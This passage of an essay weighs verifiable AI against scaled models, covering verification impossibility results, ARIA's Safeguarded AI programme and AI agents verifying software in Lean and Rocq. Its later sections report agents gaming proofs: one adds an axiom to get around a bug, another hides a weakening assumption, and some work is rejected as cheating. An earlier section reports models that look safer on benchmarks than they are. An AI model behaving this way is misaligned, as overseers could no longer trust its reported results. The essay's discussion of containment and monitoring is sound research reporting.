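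*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves something similar about AI systems that judge programs. In a simplified version, a program asks the AI whether it will ever stop running. If the AI answers "yes", the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops. Either "yes" or "no" would turn out to be false, so an AI that never makes a false claim has to say that it doesn't know, and the program stops. Anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can follow this argument and conclude that the program stops, although the AI can't say so.

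Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI can be accurate, trusted and at least as good as people at every such problem. The limit remains even if the AI only has to give probabilities correct to within 25 percentage points. There is still a program that stops at least 99% of the time and on which the AI always has to abstain. But their definition of human-level reasoning is strict, since an AI fails it by leaving one puzzle unsolved. An AI that could judge every program except these would be extremely useful.

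Other results concern the computing resources that verification needs. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal method can certify highly expressive systems without errors or omissions while using a manageable amount of computation. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that checking even simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer can take memory that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The paper accepts that narrower alignment problems may be solvable.

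One of the new results doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) measures a situation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that can reproduce its description. Hasan shows that, beyond some level of complexity, a verifier can't prove both that a situation complies with a policy and that the situation is that complex. The paper concludes that the verifier can't certify all complex situations that comply. This doesn't follow, because a safety check doesn't have to prove anything about complexity. For example, a program can check that a car stayed below 50 kilometres per hour by looking only at the recorded speeds, however complicated the rest of the recording is.

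None of these results prevents engineers from building a system whose safety they can prove. The results concern methods that have to work for every possible program, while a designer can choose the program. The tank's controller is one example. A designer can also use a programming language in which every loop has a fixed number of repetitions, so every program written in it stops. A gatekeeper can also reject any program that comes without a proof. It will then refuse some safe programs, which reduces usefulness but not safety.

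How much usefulness a system loses by being made verifiable is a practical question. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that the troublesome ones were deliberately constructed rather than typical. The impossibility results rule out a perfect verifier for arbitrary AI, but they are not a reason to prefer scaling. They also apply to scaled models, because no amount of testing can certify every safe program.

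### How well can developers align scaled models?

Developers currently align scaled models with training, tests and monitoring, and the results are mixed. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. In *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. Anthropic had raised its own rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

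This is some of the best evidence for the critics' concern, because a safety argument that relies on limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. But it isn't evidence that a verifiable design would be safer, since a system as limited as a typical symbolic planner would also get a low risk rating because of its limited capabilities.

Alignment methods for scaled models are improving too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this also works for large models, AI agents produced by scaling will do much of the work of alignment research.

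But the agents needed a way to measure each failure, which is the specification problem again. They can reduce sycophancy because researchers have a score for it, but they can't work on a failure nobody has noticed. A score may also be misleading. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, so training on such texts can make a model look safer than it is.

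Some researchers are trying to make neural networks themselves easier to inspect. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each unit is connected to only a few others. For simple tasks, they could isolate small groups of units whose workings a person can follow. Sparser networks were less capable, though increasing their size improved the trade-off between capability and interpretability. The team found it hard to keep networks understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny for a language model.

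Understanding a network can also make proofs about it shorter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. Four numbers from 0 to 63 can form almost 17 million lists, and the simplest proof of a network's accuracy checks them all. A researcher who knows how the network compares numbers can cover many lists with one argument. The shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding. But small errors added up wherever the network had no clear structure, which would probably be a much bigger problem in a language model.

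Tegmark and Omohundro want to understand networks and then replace them with verified code, and suggest practising on simple cases such as a network trained to sort lists. Dalrymple and colleagues note that it may often be easier to write a readable model of a task than to extract a readable strategy from a network. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can write down everything a strong player knows. This favours adding an external checker to a network over replacing it, at least where the rules are known.

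### The comparison nobody has run

No one seems to have directly tested whether verifiable systems are easier to align. Researchers have compared neurosymbolic and neural systems on accuracy, speed and energy use, and safety researchers have compared ways of training the same kind of network. Neither comparison shows which design is more likely to do what its users intend when both can do the same job.

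A fair test could give three teams the same budget to automate a simulated chemical plant. One would use a symbolic or neurosymbolic design, one a scaled network with ordinary alignment training, and one the same network with a verified checker. The plant's owners would write down everything they care about but show the teams only half the list. Attackers would then try to make each system misbehave. Judges would separately count violations of the requirements the teams had seen and those they hadn't, and measure how much the plant produced under each system.

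The checker should do well on the stated requirements, and the network may do better than the symbolic design on the unstated ones because it has learned more about what people usually want. If the symbolic design did better on both while producing about as much, that would be strong evidence that verifiable designs are easier to align. The organisers should repeat the test with more capable networks, since the critics mainly fear that ordinary alignment training will fail as capabilities grow.

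## What happened when verified AI was funded, and when large models began to write proofs

The British research agency ARIA set aside £59 million for a programme to develop AI with mathematical guarantees. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed new AI systems, because large companies' models were improving quickly. It later put that money into tools for writing and checking proofs. Large models have since helped very small teams verify software in weeks or months. The proofs cover what the models write, but the models themselves remain unverified.

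### ARIA's original plan

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding plan, argued that very little research was going into numerical safety guarantees because people commonly thought them impossible or impractical. It proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out what another AI's actions would do in the real world and lets that AI act only within agreed limits.

On an electricity grid, for example, one large model would help engineers describe the grid mathematically and set a limit on the probability of a blackout. Another would search for a proof that a controller keeps the probability within that limit. Engineers would turn a third model into the controller, a neural network trained to be easy to verify. A more cautious controller would take over whenever verification failed.

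All three would start from existing large models, so the plan didn't compete with scaling as Cyc did. Dalrymple quoted Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* to explain why programmers shouldn't fix in advance how the system describes the world.

| Part of the programme | Original aim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A common language for models, specifications and proofs, with a proof checker | ARIA continued it and added £18 million |
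| Machine learning | Large models adapted to describe the world, find proofs and become verifiable controllers | ARIA cancelled it before choosing a team |
| Applications | AI with guarantees in real use, such as balancing a power grid | Early projects continued, but ARIA cancelled their second round and turned to cybersecurity |

The plan also had a political purpose. Dalrymple used a simple model of competition between the main players in AI. In this model, the players could agree to use the most powerful AI only with guarantees if that path took less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI. Dalrymple guessed that people expected about 30 years and 3%, and that a successful programme could shift those expectations to 13 years and 6%. These figures are assumptions, but on this reasoning a working demonstration would have been useful mainly for changing other people's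 minds.

### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA intended to give the £18 million for machine learning to a single non-profit organisation. It first funded up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI* funding page. According to ARIA's *ta2 phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner would help create a secure facility where powerful AI stayed contained while producing narrower applications with guarantees.

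Dalrymple explained the cancellation in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, and many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably choose none of the applicants, and ARIA's technology chief suggested stopping at once. Weak proposals would also explain why ARIA expected no winner, but Dalrymple didn't mention the quality of the proposals.

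Nora Ammann, who had replaced Dalrymple as director, confirmed in the new plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million had moved to proof tools. She also gave a political reason for the new direction. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity.

On its main programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA gives one more reason for dropping the second round of applications. It had thought companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this turned out to be wrong. Keeping one powerful model in a secure facility does little good if attackers can use another, so it makes sense to protect the software they would attack. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. ARIA now wants teams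 to build such software in eight-week cycles while specialists try to break into it.

The two main reasons concerned politics and what large companies would develop anyway, not a failure of verification.

### How a proof checker works

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a language that can express both mathematics and programs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a model might write the numbers as 2j and 2k, where j and k are whole numbers. Their sum is 2(j + k), which is even because j + k is a whole number.

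Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. If the model had written 2(j × k) instead, the kernel would have rejected the step and the model could have tried again. People therefore need to trust only the kernel. Claims about programs usually cover every possible input, and the kernel checks their proofs in the same way.

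People still have to check that the formal claim means what they intended. If someone defined an even number as 2 times any fraction, Lean would accept a proof that 7 is even, because 7 is 2 × 3.5. People also have to check which axioms the proof uses and whether it relies on any step marked "sorry", the word Lean users put in place of an unfinished step. A proof that relies on such a step does not establish the claim.

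AlphaProof was an early success for this combination of search and checking. It learned by attempting millions of problems in Lean, whose kernel checked whether each attempt had succeeded. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert et al., 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, though it needed days of computing.

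By late 2026 AI was settling famous open problems. In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. On a cube, you can get from any corner to any other along at most three edges. The conjecture was that for all such shapes, the number of edges needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides. The disproof passed a check in Lean, according to Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) and Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (November 2026).

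Later that month Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack and the others support the security of some lattice systems. Lean checked the proofs, according to *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026). That confirmed the mathematics, but cryptographers still had to judge whether the attack threatened encryption in use.

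### What verified software used to cost

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports that verifying its roughly 10,000 lines of code took about 20 person-years and over 100,000 lines of proof. Ebner (2026), in *SafeJIT*, attributes about 11 of those person-years to the proof of seL4 itself and the rest to frameworks and tools. The proof has kept growing and is now about 200,000 lines long, according to Zhang (2026) in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*.

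DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether such software can resist attacks. It used seL4 and other verified components in real systems, including a helicopter, and they withstood specialists' sustained attempts to break in. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, later became ARIA's chief executive. HACMS is a good precedent for ARIA's new work on cybersecurity, but a weaker one for ARIA's original aim, because protecting machines from intruders is easier to specify than what an AI system should do.

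### What AI agents have verified

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, using Anthropic's Claude Code and Rocq, a proof system similar to Lean. One of their theorems says that if the user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds no matter what order the processors do their work in, and even if the power fails. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system prints anything, though anyone can run it and see that it does.

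Their work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program instead of the new one.

Ebner, a researcher at Microsoft, had AI agents write and verify a small JavaScript engine. The engine translates programs into machine instructions as they run, and attackers often exploit mistakes in this kind of translation. The agents proved that the engine never crashes, whatever program it runs, but not that it computes the right answers. Ebner wrote no proofs and about 180 prompts, 68 of which were just instructions to continue.

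| Software | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | About 10,000 | Over 100,000 | About 20 person-years | The kernel does what its specification requires |
| xv6 | 6,657 | About 1.6 million | 102 days, two authors | The kernel stays consistent and the console prints only permitted output |
| SafeJIT | About 6,500 | About 485,000 | Four weeks, one researcher | The engine never crashes |

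The AI-written proofs are enormous, but nobody has to read them. A computer can build and check the whole xv6 proof in about 80 minutes.

The projects proved different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. But even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich both worked on xv6 every day, they spent less than one person-year on it, under a twentieth of the effort for seL4. AI was only part of the reason, since they could also build on an official model of the processor and a mature logic for reasoning about programs that run at the same time.

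The amount of money AI saves is harder to estimate. Kaashoek and Zeldovich paid less than $3,000 for Claude subscriptions, plus the rent for several computers. But their agents processed 174 billion input tokens, which would cost about $87,000 at a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with an AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. If a person-year costs $200,000, the original work cost about $4 million. At the higher estimate, AI would cut that cost by a little over half, a much smaller saving than one would infer from the subscription fees.

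AI also makes proofs easier to maintain. Any change to xv6 moves parts of the compiled program and breaks many proofs. Agents typically repaired them in 35 minutes, after two prompts.

### Where AI-written proofs still go wrong

Experts guided both projects closely. Kaashoek and Zeldovich wrote about 6,000 prompts and found that the agents were poor at inventing the concepts that keep a large proof manageable. When the agents reasoned about the file system in terms of individual blocks on the disk, the proofs became too complicated to finish. The agents succeeded after the researchers made them reason about files and directories.

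*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without this guidance on 43 software projects, allowing 90 minutes for each. The agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects, and there were ten that no agent completed. Newer models or more time would probably help. In a few cases agents replaced an efficient algorithm with a slower one that was easier to verify, so even in ordinary software, requiring a proof can reduce performance.

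Agents also do better when people have already done part of the work. *SeVerus* (2026) cites a result in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the tasks in an earlier benchmark, at an average cost of $13.65. But as *SeVerus* removed more of the surrounding proof from existing projects, agents succeeded less often and cost more.

Software can have a serious defect even when its proof is correct. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes AI-written security software in which an encoder worked for only one set of parameters. A key derivation method also passed every check even though its parts were in the wrong order. In one of the paper's cases, the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered.

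The proof missed two of Ebner's bugs because it relied on an inaccurate description of the computer. The agent had wrongly assumed that memory addresses would always stay below a certain size and that the processor would always detect newly written instructions. Ebner asked a different agent to attack the safety claim, and it found both problems in minutes.

Some agents also take shortcuts. One agent working on xv6 changed the code and added an axiom to get around a bug instead of finding it. Another proved that files survive a crash, but its theorem assumed that every restart began with a fresh copy of the original disk. The agent had recorded this flaw in a long document that the researchers hadn't read in full. In the tests by Ye and colleagues, 14% of the best agent's failures were cases where graders rejected its work for cheating.

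The proof checker's kernel makes a false step very hard to hide, so dishonest or careless agents are much less dangerous here than in ordinary programming. But people have to check that the agents haven't changed the claim being proved. For xv6, that claim depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a processor model of over 21,000 lines. That is a lot to check for an operating system with 6,657 lines of code, though other projects can reuse the processor model.

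### Did scaling help the alternative?

Scaling has clearly helped people verify software and mathematics, and ARIA was largely right to expect large models to learn to write proofs without its help. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that a general coding agent did better than systems designed specially for proofs. A dedicated team might have spent much of its £18 million on tools that were soon out of date. The benefit extends beyond companies' private models. In Pirzada and colleagues' tests on program loops, a model that anyone can download got the best result, running on a single local machine.

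None of this verifies the models. The theorem about xv6 doesn't restrict what Claude does in a conversation. ARIA also wanted more than proofs from the cancelled team, including neural controllers that engineers could verify and that would outperform ordinary ones. The results on verified code are no evidence that large companies have built such controllers, and networks trained to be easy to verify are still much less accurate than ordinary ones.

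ARIA dropped the work on verifiable controllers because it expected scaling to provide much of what the team would have developed. This is a small example of scaling drawing money away from one kind of verifiable AI, while another kind, proof tools, gained. The controllers were not fully a rival design, because they would have started as large models, and the money stayed within verification.

Verified software can also limit what an unverified model does. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox to the xv6 operating system and proved that a program inside it can't change any files except those already open to it. The proof holds whoever wrote the program, even if it was a hostile AI. But it doesn't cover information leaks between programs, and no sandbox can stop a model from giving bad advice.

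Security experts see some promise in this approach. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 of them what mattered most for AI security, and provable mechanisms to block specific dangerous AI actions came ninth. One co-author runs a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents, although independent reviewers checked the recommendations for bias.

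ARIA's tools may in turn help large companies improve their models. Dalrymple hopes that companies will train models on tasks such as verifying a firewall, where a model has to prove that its code works in every case and can't earn its reward by passing a few tests. This would make the models better at writing proofs, but it wouldn't make the models themselves easier to verify. Ammann acknowledges that how much AI can help with verification depends on how aligned and reliable the models are, so the programme still depends partly on the ordinary alignment methods it was meant to improve on.

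### What a single programme can show

ARIA's decision shows that Dalrymple, a leading supporter of mathematical guarantees, no longer thought a dedicated machine-learning team was worth the money. That is useful evidence because Dalrymple had strong reasons to want the original plan to succeed, but it is still one person's forecast, made when large models were improving unusually fast. The decision isn't evidence that verifiable controllers would have failed, because ARIA stopped before anyone had built and tested them at scale.

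The programme also can't show how much difference public money made. The xv6 and SafeJIT projects relied on commercial models and existing proof languages, so AI would probably have made verification cheaper without ARIA.

Before the programme ends in late 2027, ARIA could test whether its tools add anything by asking several teams to build and verify the same security software. A random half would get ARIA's tools, and the rest would use only a commercial coding agent. ARIA's specialists would then attack all the results without knowing which teams had used its tools. If the teams with ARIA's tools finished sooner or left fewer weaknesses, public funding would have added something that scaling alone had not. Someone would have to fund a separate trial to learn whether the cancelled controllers were a good idea, comparing them with ordinary controllers on the same power grid.
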